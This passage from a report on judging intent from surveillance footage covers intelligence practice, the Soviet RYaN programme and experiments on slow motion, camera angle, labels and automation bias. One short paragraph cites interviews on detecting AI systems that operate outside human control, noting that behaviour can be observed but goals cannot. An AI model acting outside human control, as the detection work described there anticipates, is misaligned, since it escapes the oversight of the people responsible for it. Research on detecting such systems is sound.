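Another AI model judged whether the recordings supported the events. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events, but it counted partly supported or uncertain events as unsupported, so not all of these errors were invented events. The recordings were also harder than routine footage, since most came from news outlets and many showed serious incidents. F1 scores were lowest, between 37.8 and 49.7, where there was shouting or crowd noise. Disputes about who started a fight probably arise most often in those situations.

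Errors in identifying the speaker matter most for judging intent. All four systems transcribed words fairly accurately, and the best got fewer than 6% of them wrong. But "I'm going to hit you" is evidence of what a person intends only if the transcript attributes it to the person who said it. Mustafa and Husain list threats credited to the wrong speaker among the worst errors a suspect could face. A reviewer who reads the transcript without playing the recording could blame the wrong person for a clear statement of intent.

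## What intelligence analysts have learned about estimating intentions

Intelligence services were judging intent long before anyone used software to do it, and they have more time and more sources than an operator watching a platform. They distinguish an opponent's *capabilities* (what its forces could do) from its *intentions* (what its leaders plan to do). Analysts generally find intentions much harder to estimate.

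### Why intentions are harder than capabilities

Armed forces are hard to hide because they live in known garrisons, move in large numbers and have to train. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, concluded that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them" (quoted in Keren Yarhi-Milo, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2013). He recalled that from the mid-1960s the United States knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had, and where, but not why it needed so many.

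Intentions are hard to estimate partly because leaders can keep them secret. Moving a tank division takes thousands of people, but only a handful need to know why it is moving, and they may lie about it. Sometimes the leaders have not yet decided, so there is no intention to discover. In March 1979 the Soviet leadership turned down the Afghan government's requests for troops. In December a small group around Leonid Brezhnev reversed that decision, and the invasion began about two weeks later. A spy who had copied the minutes of the March meetings would have had strong evidence that the Soviet Union would not send troops, and that forecast would have been wrong.

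Even a deployment that everyone can see could have any of several purposes. A government that sends 60,000 troops to a border may be planning an invasion, may fear one, or may want concessions in a negotiation. In all three cases it needs the troops to look ready to fight, so a satellite photograph does little to show which purpose it has.

### Lists of warning signs

Cynthia Grabo worked on warnings of attack for the US Defense Department for 30 years. Her *Warning Intelligence* (1987) traces the specialty to the late 1940s, particularly to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Analysts began to list the things a state might do before going to war, such as calling up reservists, and they used the word *indication* for evidence that one of these things was happening. Grabo approves of the word because an indication, like a cough, is only a symptom and leaves room for doubt about the cause.

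An indicator list is a set of events chosen in the hope that they are more common before an attack than at other times. The analyst still has to judge what the events mean, and Grabo thought most of the difficulty was in this judgement. She writes that studies of warning failures often attributed them more to poor analysis than to a lack of information. Receiving many reports can even make analysts sceptical, since they may wonder why an enemy who wanted surprise would be so obvious.

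Grabo's example of Pearl Harbor suggests that detection does not always come before judgement. The Americans had reconnaissance aircraft that could have searched for the Japanese fleet, but did not make full use of them. She attributes failures of this kind to an inadequate assessment of the threat. Commanders who think an attack unlikely will not send aircraft to look for one, so a judgement about intent can determine which events anyone detects.

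Grabo also warns against relying on the latest reports. Most crises develop over months, and there is often a lull just before an attack. An analyst who remembers what happened in the spring may understand an August crisis better than a watch officer who has read every message since midnight. She therefore wanted some analysts to do nothing but study indications in depth. Control room operators who are shown only current alerts can't see how a situation has developed over those months.

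Warnings are hard to check afterwards. If a government reinforces a border and no attack follows, it may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have planned to attack. The same problem arises with the guards who stop everyone they expect to steal.

### Testing explanations against one another

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published, examines how analysts reason from evidence. Heuer thought that most analysts intuitively picked the explanation that seemed most likely, looked for evidence that supported it, and stopped when they found some. But the same evidence often supports other explanations too. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness.

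His remedy, set out in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is to list all the reasonable explanations first and then compare each piece of evidence with every one. The table below applies this method to the 60,000 troops, using invented evidence.

| Evidence | Plans to attack | Fears an attack | Wants concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 troops and their tanks are at the border | Fits | Fits | Fits |
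| The president says he does not want war | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| State television films the troops arriving | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Engineers lay mines across the roads to the border | Against | Fits | Against |
| The army has brought fuel for only three days | Against | Against | Fits |

The presence of the troops is the most alarming fact, but it does not help to choose between the explanations. The president's statement does not help either, because he would probably make it in any case. Heuer calls evidence *diagnostic* if it changes the relative likelihood of the explanations. He tells analysts to remove all other evidence from the table, then look for the explanation with the least evidence against it. An attack has three items against it here, and the other two explanations have one each.

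Counting items of evidence is only a rough guide, because some items are much stronger than others. Heuer suggests that analysts can instead estimate how probable each item would be under each explanation. A likelihood ratio compares these same probabilities, but here they come from an analyst's judgement rather than from counts of past cases.

Next, the analyst asks which items the conclusion depends on. If the army has hidden a fuel depot in a forest, the last row no longer holds. No evidence then counts against fear of an attack, and it becomes a better explanation than a wish for concessions. Finding out about the fuel is therefore more useful than counting the tanks again. The analyst should also be suspicious of the television pictures, because a government planning an attack could easily stage them to look as if it were bluffing. Finally, the analyst should report the likelihood of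 every explanation and name future events that would change the ranking, such as engineers clearing the mines.

The table includes only the explanations that analysts thought of. This one has no column for the possibility that the president has not decided and will attack only if the talks fail. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so he recommends asking a group of analysts with different backgrounds. He does not promise that the procedure will produce the right answer.

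Heuer is particularly wary of the phrase "there is no evidence that". Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. Heuer argues that the agencies should have considered whether India was hiding preparations for a test, and whether they could realistically have expected to see any evidence if it was. It is much harder for analysts to estimate how well a foreign government can keep a secret than how large an explosion a seismic network would miss.

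### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis studied why governments misread one another. People tend to fit new information into what they already believe, and he argued that they also tend to see another government's actions as more planned and coordinated than they are. Observers who agree about what a state did can still disagree about what the action means, because they have different theories about which actions indicate which intentions.

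Yarhi-Milo studied how such judgements are made in practice. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former decision-makers and intelligence officials. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. In each case, she looked at whether assessments of the adversary's intentions changed when a possible indicator changed, and at the reasons people gave for their assessments in their own documents.

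She compared three theories. The first is that observers infer intentions from military capabilities, especially when these grow or shrink. The second is that they rely on other actions that involve serious risk or commitment, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Observers learn little from an action that involves neither, because a friendly government and a hostile one could both take it. Her own theory, *selective attention*, is that leaders and intelligence services look at different things. She expected leaders to trust vivid information, such as impressions from a personal meeting, and whatever fitted their existing views. She expected intelligence services to rely on what they knew best, usually the size and quality of the adversary's forces.

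In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, gave President Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski thought Soviet forces were in Ethiopia as part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union was exploiting opportunities as they arose. In 1979 reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused a panic in Washington, which subsided once officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962. The reports were right that the brigade existed, but it had looked like a hostile move because it seemed new.

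The invasion of Afghanistan that December changed Carter's mind about Soviet goals but not Vance's. Carter had met Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal and Brezhnev's explanation for it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive. The two men agreed on what had happened, and the invasion was about as costly a signal as a state can send.

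US intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was determined to expand. But all of them based their estimates mainly on Soviet military power. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive. The politicians hardly mentioned the military build-up when explaining their views, even though Brzezinski could have used it to support his.

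Across the three cases, Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two theories. Her study is a limited guide to who should judge intent, because all three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships and she deliberately did not ask whose judgements were correct. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, but her findings do not show whether they would do better to listen.

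The findings suggest that organisations risk using whatever they measure well to judge intentions, which are harder to measure. The agencies had detailed figures on Soviet weapons, but nobody had a good way to measure Soviet plans, so they judged the plans from the figures. A security company with excellent data on how long people stand near a fence may be tempted to judge their intentions from that data.

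### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack

In 1981 the Soviet Union began RYaN, an intelligence operation named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security service, used it to look for Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the biggest Soviet peacetime intelligence operation. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group, notes that the West had never contemplated such a strike.

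The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs in politics, the armed forces, the intelligence services and civil defence. Some instructions to agents were strange. In a February 1983 telegram, which the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky passed to the British, the KGB told its London office to watch for an increase in the price paid to blood donors, even though British donors are unpaid.

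According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the Soviets created a computer program in 1979 to estimate the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a declassified report by a US presidential advisory board, which found that the program used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and that Soviet leaders depended on it heavily during the war scare. Each weight set how much an indicator counted, so somebody had to decide in advance what each event implied about American plans. The program could add up those judgements quickly but could not test whether they were right.

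The surviving monthly reports, all titled *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, show how much ordinary activity the KGB recorded as signs of an attack, including preparations for disarmament. The reports did not conclude that an attack was coming. The October 1986 report noted a "palpable increase" in the activity of NATO's leading committees after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, though allies would naturally consult after a summit on nuclear disarmament. The September 1987 report included NATO's discussions about the consequences of eliminating intermediate-range missiles. The November 1987 report included Able Archer, a NATO command exercise, a month before the two leaders signed a treaty to destroy those missiles.

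The list was built around a single explanation, so nobody had to ask how common each event would be if NATO had no plan to attack. Skipping that question can greatly distort the estimated risk. As an invented example, suppose an analyst puts the odds of a planned attack at 1 to 10,000. He then receives ten reports of indicators and judges each to be twice as likely if an attack is coming. If he treats the reports as independent, he doubles the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024 to reach about 1 to 10. But all ten reports may have come from a single annual exercise that NATO would hold whether or not it planned to attack, in which case the correct multiplier is close to one.

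Soviet officers had reason to take exercises seriously because Warsaw Pact manoeuvres had preceded the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. They also saw some dangers in their method. Markus Wolf's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records talks in East Berlin between the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service. The KGB's General Shapkin warned against being deceived by the sheer number of indicators. He wanted to include only measures that a surprise attack would require, and thought it better still to obtain the West's own attack plans.

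Shapkin also explained why the absence of indicators would not be very reassuring. About a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so NATO could attack without taking all the measures on the list. He was right about that, so missing signs were weak evidence against an attack. But the signs that did appear also had to be weak evidence for one, at least if NATO often did the same things in peacetime. An analyst who gives little weight to missing signs and a lot to those that appear will become more alarmed almost whatever happens.

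The organisation of the work made this worse. According to the notes of the meeting, analysts were to study captured documents "from the RYAN perspective". The KGB had set aside 300 posts for the programme, and officers abroad were to receive tasks derived from the indicator list without seeing the list. An officer who did not know why headquarters wanted a fact could not easily point out an innocent reason for it. According to Gordievsky, officers in London reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though the officers did not believe in them, and the reports then alarmed Moscow.

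### What historians dispute about 1983

In November 1983 NATO held that year's Able Archer exercise, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The exercise came six weeks after a Soviet warning system had falsely reported a missile attack, and shortly before new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany. In the usual account, RYaN led Soviet leaders to suspect that the exercise was cover for a real strike, and the world came close to nuclear war.

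Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, how much RYaN contributed to their fear, and how close they came to acting. The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents that support Gordievsky's description of the programme and show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. History News Network cites a *Pravda* article from that November in which the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, acknowledged that it was hard to tell a NATO exercise from an attack. The article is weaker evidence than the private documents, because Ustinov risked nothing by saying this publicly and had reason to make NATO's exercises look reckless whether or not he was afraid.

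Guillem Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues from Stasi reports that the usual account of RYaN's central role is probably wrong. Wolf's note gives this view some support. The KGB created its RYaN division only in July 1984, eight months after the exercise, and in August its instructions to officers abroad were still rather general "due to a lack of experiences". In 1983, then, the programme may not have been able to give Moscow a clear warning, even a false one. But Soviet leaders could have been afraid for other reasons, so doubts about RYaN do not show that there was no scare.

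The dispute is hard to settle because many Soviet archives remain closed. Four decades later, historians have the same kind of difficulty judging Soviet intentions that the KGB had judging American ones. Much of what historians know about the programme comes from East German files, which the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* introduced in translation.

### Planning against capabilities alone

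Military planners traditionally avoid the problem by preparing for what an opponent could do and disregarding what it seems to want. The main argument for this is that a government can change its intentions in an afternoon but needs years to build an army, so a state that wrongly relied on its neighbour's friendly intentions could not catch up quickly. The political scientist John Mearsheimer goes further, arguing that because no authority stands above states to protect them, their leaders must "assume the worst" about one another.

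Some people who study how to detect AI systems operating outside human control also doubt that intent is a useful starting point. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners. They consulted three of them about behavioural signs, and all three questioned whether detection could be based on intent, with one saying that observers can see behaviour but not goals.

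Planners find it harder to disregard intentions than the doctrine suggests. British submarines carry missiles that could destroy Washington, yet the United States does not prepare for a British attack. Someone has already judged that Britain does not want to attack, and the doctrine applies only to states that have not been ruled out in this way. Assuming the worst about those states is also an estimate of their intentions, made without looking at the evidence.

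The assumption can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two neighbours want only to be safe, but one adds two divisions in case the other attacks. The second sees more troops, assumes the worst and adds three. The first now seems to have evidence that it was right to worry. Jervis and others call this the *security dilemma*, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. Charles Glaser, whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, adds that a build-up can persuade the other side that a state is "inherently more dangerous" than it had thought, so the arms race damages trust as well as costing money.

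Restraint could be disastrous against a government that wants to expand, as Nazi Germany did. Jervis argued that firmness may deter an aggressor but provoke a frightened state, while reassurance may calm a frightened state but encourage an aggressor. A government can use an adversary's capabilities to decide how large a reserve to keep, but it needs some estimate of intent to decide whether to threaten, negotiate or wait.

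The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why. Spy plane photographs had established that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites military scholars who argue that President Kennedy's central problem was judging how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. More photographs of the missiles would not have told him. He learned something about it by ordering a naval blockade. Soviet leaders then had to choose between challenging the US Navy and turning their ships around, and several ships turned back.

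## Experiments on people who judge intent

A control room operator may have only a short, silent clip from which to judge someone's intent. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people judge intent from material like this. They usually show the same act to different groups in different ways and compare the answers. If the groups disagree, at least one way of showing the act is misleading. It can be hard to tell which, because often nobody knows what the person in the video intended.

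### Slow-motion replay

John Lewis shot and killed a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007, and the jury at his trial repeatedly saw the shooting in slow motion. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), his lawyer argued on appeal that the replays had made a reflex look intentional, but the court rejected the argument.

Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse (2016) reported four experiments in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*. The 1,610 participants watched surveillance footage of a real murder or a broadcast of violent contact in American football, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw slow motion judged the act to be more intentional. The football clip showed a banned helmet-to-helmet tackle. Samarrai (2016), in *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading*, reports that slow-motion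 viewers thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet and had more opportunity to avoid doing so.

The researchers used the answers about the murder to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. At normal speed, 39 juries would have been unanimous for conviction before deliberating, compared with 150 in slow motion. If jurors decide independently, these figures imply a smaller effect on individual viewers, with the share ready to convict rising from about 76% to 85%.

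Caruso and his co-authors think that slow motion makes viewers feel the person had more time to plan. Telling viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, showing the video at both speeds also reduced the effect without eliminating it.

A mistaken sense of time is probably not the whole explanation. Viewers who know a clip's speed could correct for it, since, as *Time and video speed perception* points out, multiplying the clip's length by its speed gives the original duration. In *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2022), forty people watched four basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed, and half of the viewers saw the speed on the screen. Those viewers gave lower ratings of intent overall, and the information may also have improved their estimates of how long the fouls had lasted. But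 their ratings of intent still rose as the video slowed down, by as much as the other viewers' ratings did.

The evidence from professional referees is mixed. Spitz and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion made football referees more likely to choose a more severe card, but they did not ask about intent directly. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 60 incidents from foreign leagues to 80 officials from the top two English divisions and asked whether the contact was deliberate. The officials judged it deliberate in about 54% of cases in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference small enough to be chance.

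Slow motion did, however, make the officials harsher on incidents for which the original referee had shown a red card, and more lenient on those that had earned a yellow. Mather and Breivik conclude that it sharpened the distinction between the two. But every clip lasted six seconds, so a clip at quarter speed showed only a second and a half of play and left out most of the build-up. The officials may have been responding to the missing context as well as to the speed.

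These results do not necessarily contradict Caruso's. His football experiment used a single tackle and people recruited online, whereas the English officials judge physical contact for a living. Experience may protect people from the bias in situations they know well. Camera operators may not gain the same protection, because they often never learn whether a person they watched meant any harm.

Football's rule-makers already separate events from intent in a similar way. Their protocol for video referees, which Mather and Breivik quote, advises that slow motion "should only be used for facts", such as the point of contact. Referees should watch at normal speed to judge the intensity of a foul or whether a handball was an offence. A control room could easily adopt the same rule. Mather and Breivik also tested whether it matters which version an official sees first. The order made no significant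 difference to judgements of intent, but the contact seemed heavier when the slow version came first.

### Where the camera is

*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared footage from cameras worn on a person's body with footage from cameras that film from a short distance, as a police car's dashboard camera does. Across eight experiments, viewers of body camera footage saw less intent in the wearer's actions than viewers of the other footage did. The table gives average ratings from five of the experiments, and higher numbers mean more intentional.

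| What people watched | People in the experiment | Body camera | Dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window | 250 | 5.10 | 5.61 |
| One man bumping into another | 105 | 2.66 | 3.25 |
| One woman bumping into another | 220 | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| Simple deliberate acts, with the wearer's body out of view | 308 | 4.97 | 6.40 |
| An officer startling a driver, who then crashes | 203 | 3.09 | 3.63 |

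Psychologists often report such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. For the real police incidents in the first row, *d* was 0.43. In a randomly chosen pair with one viewer from each group, the dashboard viewer would give the higher rating about 62% of the time. The effect was larger for blame (0.63) and for recommended punishment (0.76).

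The simple deliberate acts are the most informative, because the right answer is known. The actors plainly meant to tip over a cup, drop a magazine, kick over a bin and pull down a stuffed animal. Viewers who could not see the wearer's body were less sure that these acts were deliberate. When the wearer's arms or feet were visible, the average rating rose to 6.46, about the same as for the dashboard view. In this case the body camera footage misled viewers, apparently because it hid the wearer.

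Turner and colleagues also tested whether body camera viewers excuse the wearer because they see events from his side. Asking people to take the wearer's perspective made no difference, and neither did changing whether an innocent person was hurt. Showing his name and photograph did not bring the intent ratings back up either, so viewers seem to need to see him move.

A ceiling camera in a station, like a dashboard camera, shows everyone from outside. A guard's body camera shows a traveller fully but very little of the guard. If the two struggle, a reviewer who relies on the body camera footage may see more intent in the traveller's movements than in the guard's. Showing the reviewer both recordings might help, although nobody in these experiments watched the same act from both angles.

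The participants in the experiment with the startled driver were people in Chicago who were eligible for jury duty. Those who read only the police report saw the least intent in the officer's actions, with an average rating of 2.10, yet 73% of them would have indicted him for assault. The figure was 71% among those who also saw the dashboard video and 49% among those who saw the body camera video. The researchers had not expected this result. Judgements of intent only weakly predicted decisions to indict, so an organisation cannot assume that correcting one will correct the other.

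### What viewers bring to the footage

People can watch the same recording from the same angle and still disagree. *Scott v. Harris* (2007) concerned a police officer, Timothy Scott, who ended a car chase by ramming Victor Harris's car. The crash left Harris paralysed. Eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices thought that a video of the chase left no room for reasonable disagreement, and the court put the video on its website so that the public could judge for themselves.

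In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,347 Americans. About three quarters agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming him. The table compares average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). "Hierarchs" scored high on a questionnaire measuring support for traditional authority and social roles, and "egalitarians" scored low.

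| Statement | Egalitarians | Hierarchs | Black viewers | White viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death | 4.90 | 5.05 | 4.42 | 5.03 |
| The chase was not worth the danger to the public | 3.52 | 2.84 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| The danger justified ramming the car | 4.14 | 4.73 | 3.51 | 4.55 |

Egalitarians and hierarchs almost agreed about how dangerous the driving was. After the researchers accounted for race, income and other characteristics, this difference in values had no significant effect on answers about the danger, but it did affect answers to the other two questions. This gives some support for asking about events and judgements separately. However, Black and white viewers differed on all three questions, including the one about danger, which was the closest to a description of what happened.

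Both sides in the case accepted that Scott had hit the car deliberately and knew he might kill Harris, and the study did not measure how viewers perceived his intent. Viewers with the same information about his state of mind still disagreed about whether he was justified, much as readers of Knobe's story disagreed about what to call the chairman's indifference.

A later experiment found that sympathies can also change which events people report. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked people to act as jurors and watch a video of a demonstration. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the policy that barred openly gay people from serving. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that viewers disagreed about whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians'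 faces and blocked their way, depending on whether the supposed cause suited the viewers' values.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that the law in the experiment prohibited *intentionally* obstructing or threatening people. The jurors therefore had to decide both what had happened and what the protesters intended from the same few minutes of video. Software that measured whether anyone could get through the door would give the same answer whichever of the two causes the protest was for. This is a good reason to let machines establish disputed events, because the people who would otherwise do it may not be neutral.

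Viewers also explain the same behaviour differently depending on who they think did it. ASU News' *Female police officers' use of force seen as more justified* (2020) describes an experiment in which Salerno and Sanchez showed 452 people the same video of an officer using force, but varied what the viewers believed about the officer's gender and race. When viewers thought the officer was a man, they were more likely to attribute the force to traits such as aggressiveness, and they trusted him less.

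### The tendency to see purpose or hostility

Some psychologists think that people assume an act is intentional unless they have a reason to think otherwise. In *It's No Accident* (2008), Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe either a deliberate act or an accident. The half who had to answer quickly called more of the acts intentional. Rosset concluded that recognising an accident takes extra thought, which people may not manage in a hurry.

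Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) presented evidence against this in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*. The wording of Rosset's sentences may also explain part of her result, since "he set the house on fire" presents the fire as something a person did, unlike "the house caught fire while he was cooking". Either way, operators also have to answer quickly, which is another reason to keep intent out of the wording of alerts.

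People with *hostile attribution bias* readily see hostility in ambiguous acts. In an experiment with 90 schoolboys, Kenneth Dodge (1980) led each boy to believe that another boy had spoiled a puzzle he was working on. Aggressive boys reacted much like non-aggressive boys when the other boy appeared to have acted out of spite or to have been trying to help. When his purpose was unclear, the aggressive boys retaliated as if he had been hostile, while the non-aggressive boys held back.

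Verhoef and colleagues (2019) combined 111 studies of more than 29,000 children and found a modest relationship between hostile attribution and aggressive behaviour, with an average *d* of about 0.33. Although the data come from children, they suggest that two security operators may differ consistently in how they read unclear behaviour. A manager could check for this by having both operators review the same clips. The finding does not show that security staff in general tend to see hostility.

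### Intentions that people can read from movement

When an intention affects how someone moves, observers can sometimes recognise it from the movement. In *Decoding Intentions from Movement Kinematics* (2016), Andrea Cavallo, Cristina Becchio and colleagues filmed people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour from it. Observers saw only the reach and had to say which action would follow. They were right more often than chance, and did best on reaches in which the measurable differences were clearest. This fits Gallagher and Zahavi's view that people can see some intentions in action.

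People's ability to judge intent from movement has limits. Cavallo and colleagues found that observers used only some of the features that distinguished the two kinds of reach, so a program that measured the whole movement might do better than a person. In *To Eat or Not to Eat?* (2013), Naish and colleagues found that people's hands moved differently when they planned to eat what they were reaching for, but observers did not notice the difference.

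Judgements that are better than chance may also be of little use when the intention is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that observers watching people walk correctly identify 60% of saboteurs as saboteurs and 60% of everyone else as harmless. A saboteur is then 1.5 times as likely as anyone else to be picked out, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. At the rail yard, being picked out would raise the probability that a person intends sabotage from one in 100,000 to about one in 67,000.

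Tom Troscianko and colleagues (2004) came closer to real security work in *What Happens Next?* They collected 100 scenes from British street cameras, of which 18 led to fights or vandalism. Another 18 looked similar but ended peacefully, and the remaining 64 were ordinary. The clips stopped before any crime, and viewers rated how likely one was. Both the 50 professional observers and the 50 untrained ones could tell the scenes that led to crime from the rest, including the similar ones. Gestures and body position seemed to help most.

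This is the best evidence here that people can anticipate harm from surveillance video, because the researchers knew how each scene had ended. The professionals did no better overall than the untrained viewers, possibly because most of them were men. A second experiment did not rule out that women are better at the task. Crime followed in 18% of the scenes, far more often than on an ordinary street, so a larger share of the same viewers' alarms would be false in real surveillance work.

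### Following the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied it by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something that other, fully reliable instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

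Limiting the software to event reports addresses only part of this problem. The operator cannot follow a bad recommendation to treat someone as a thief if the software never makes one. But she may still stop looking for events that the software has not reported, as the students did. Even if she judges intent well, she will then judge only the people in the alerts.

Explaining the machine's output does not reliably help. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments in which most participants paid little attention to explanations. Some of those who did pay attention became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Other people reject correct advice because it comes from a machine.

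Making people commit to a decision first works a little better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of forcing 199 people to think before accepting an AI system's advice, including asking for their own decision before showing it. According to Miller, this slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall performance. It was also the approach participants liked least, which matters if operators must use it for a whole shift.

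### Whether a label changes the judgement

An operator who sees the word "suspicious" before watching a clip may judge it differently from one who sees "person in marked area for 20 minutes". Older research makes this plausible, because it found that changing one verb in a question changed how people reported an event. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students gave an average estimate of 40.5 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other, and 31.8 when it said they "contacted" each other.

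The effect extends beyond estimates of speed. Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* mentions 2024 research by Feigenson and colleagues, who found that a lawyer's description of a video could influence what jurors saw in it. In *But did they get it “right”?*, Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022) showed all participants the same police body camera video but gave each person one of four accounts of how the incident ended. Participants who were told that the civilian had a weapon judged the officers' actions more appropriate.

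A machine's conclusion can have a similar influence. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked people to compare pairs of faces, some of which came with an earlier decision about whether they belonged to the same person. The decision shifted people's judgements, whether they thought it came from a computer or a human. Identity is closer to an event than to a motive, because someone can check it. A label about intent might influence an operator more, because she has less evidence to weigh against it, or it might influence her less if she regards intent as her own area of expertise.

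None of these experiments compared "suspicious" with a neutral description of the same alert. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing operators clips with known outcomes, along with one of three messages: the accusing label, the neutral description, or only a time and place. They would need to count the harmless people whom operators wrongly reported and the harmful ones they missed. If a label made operators report more harmless people as well as more harmful ones, it would have lowered their threshold for reporting without improving their judgement. The test should also cover how the message appears, because French operators who worked with camera software disagreed about whether it should highlight things on the screen.

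### Evidence for and against several explanations

Miller proposes that software should stop recommending answers and instead help people test their own. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*. It resembles Heuer's method for intelligence analysts, except that software would supply much of the evidence.

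Suppose a camera shows a woman cutting through a bicycle lock. Software like Bluster would report a probable theft and point to the bolt cutters. Software like Prudence would let the operator consider both theft and a lost key. It might show that a woman in the same coat had ridden up on the bicycle that morning and locked it there, which would be hard to explain if she were a thief. Or it might show that the bicycle had been there for a week. Either recording would help the operator more than a percentage likelihood of theft would.

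This approach blurs the separation between events and motives. To list the bolt cutters as evidence of theft, the software needs some model of how thieves behave, and someone has to decide which explanations it will consider. A system could avoid this by retrieving earlier recordings of the woman and the bicycle without sorting them. The operator would then have to work out what each recording implied, which takes longer but leaves the judgement of motive with her.

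The case for the idea was at first mostly theoretical. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. The vote only measured preference, and Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that helped them most. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Towards the New XAI*. People estimated house prices using software that gave either a recommendation or evidence for and against each price range. Those given evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software when it was wrong, though they were slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

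Tests of Heuer's method have been less encouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known probabilistic answer and randomly assigned some of them to use the method. Those analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Showing people several explanations does not ensure that they will weigh the evidence correctly.

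House prices also differ from motives in that thousands of past sales show how each feature of a house affects its price, while a railway has no comparable record of why people left suitcases.

The other obstacle is time, because Miller intends his approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, made by people who have time to explore the options. An operator who receives 40 alerts an hour has 90 seconds for each, so she could use the approach only for the few cases where she is considering sending a guard or calling the police.

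### Conditions in a control room

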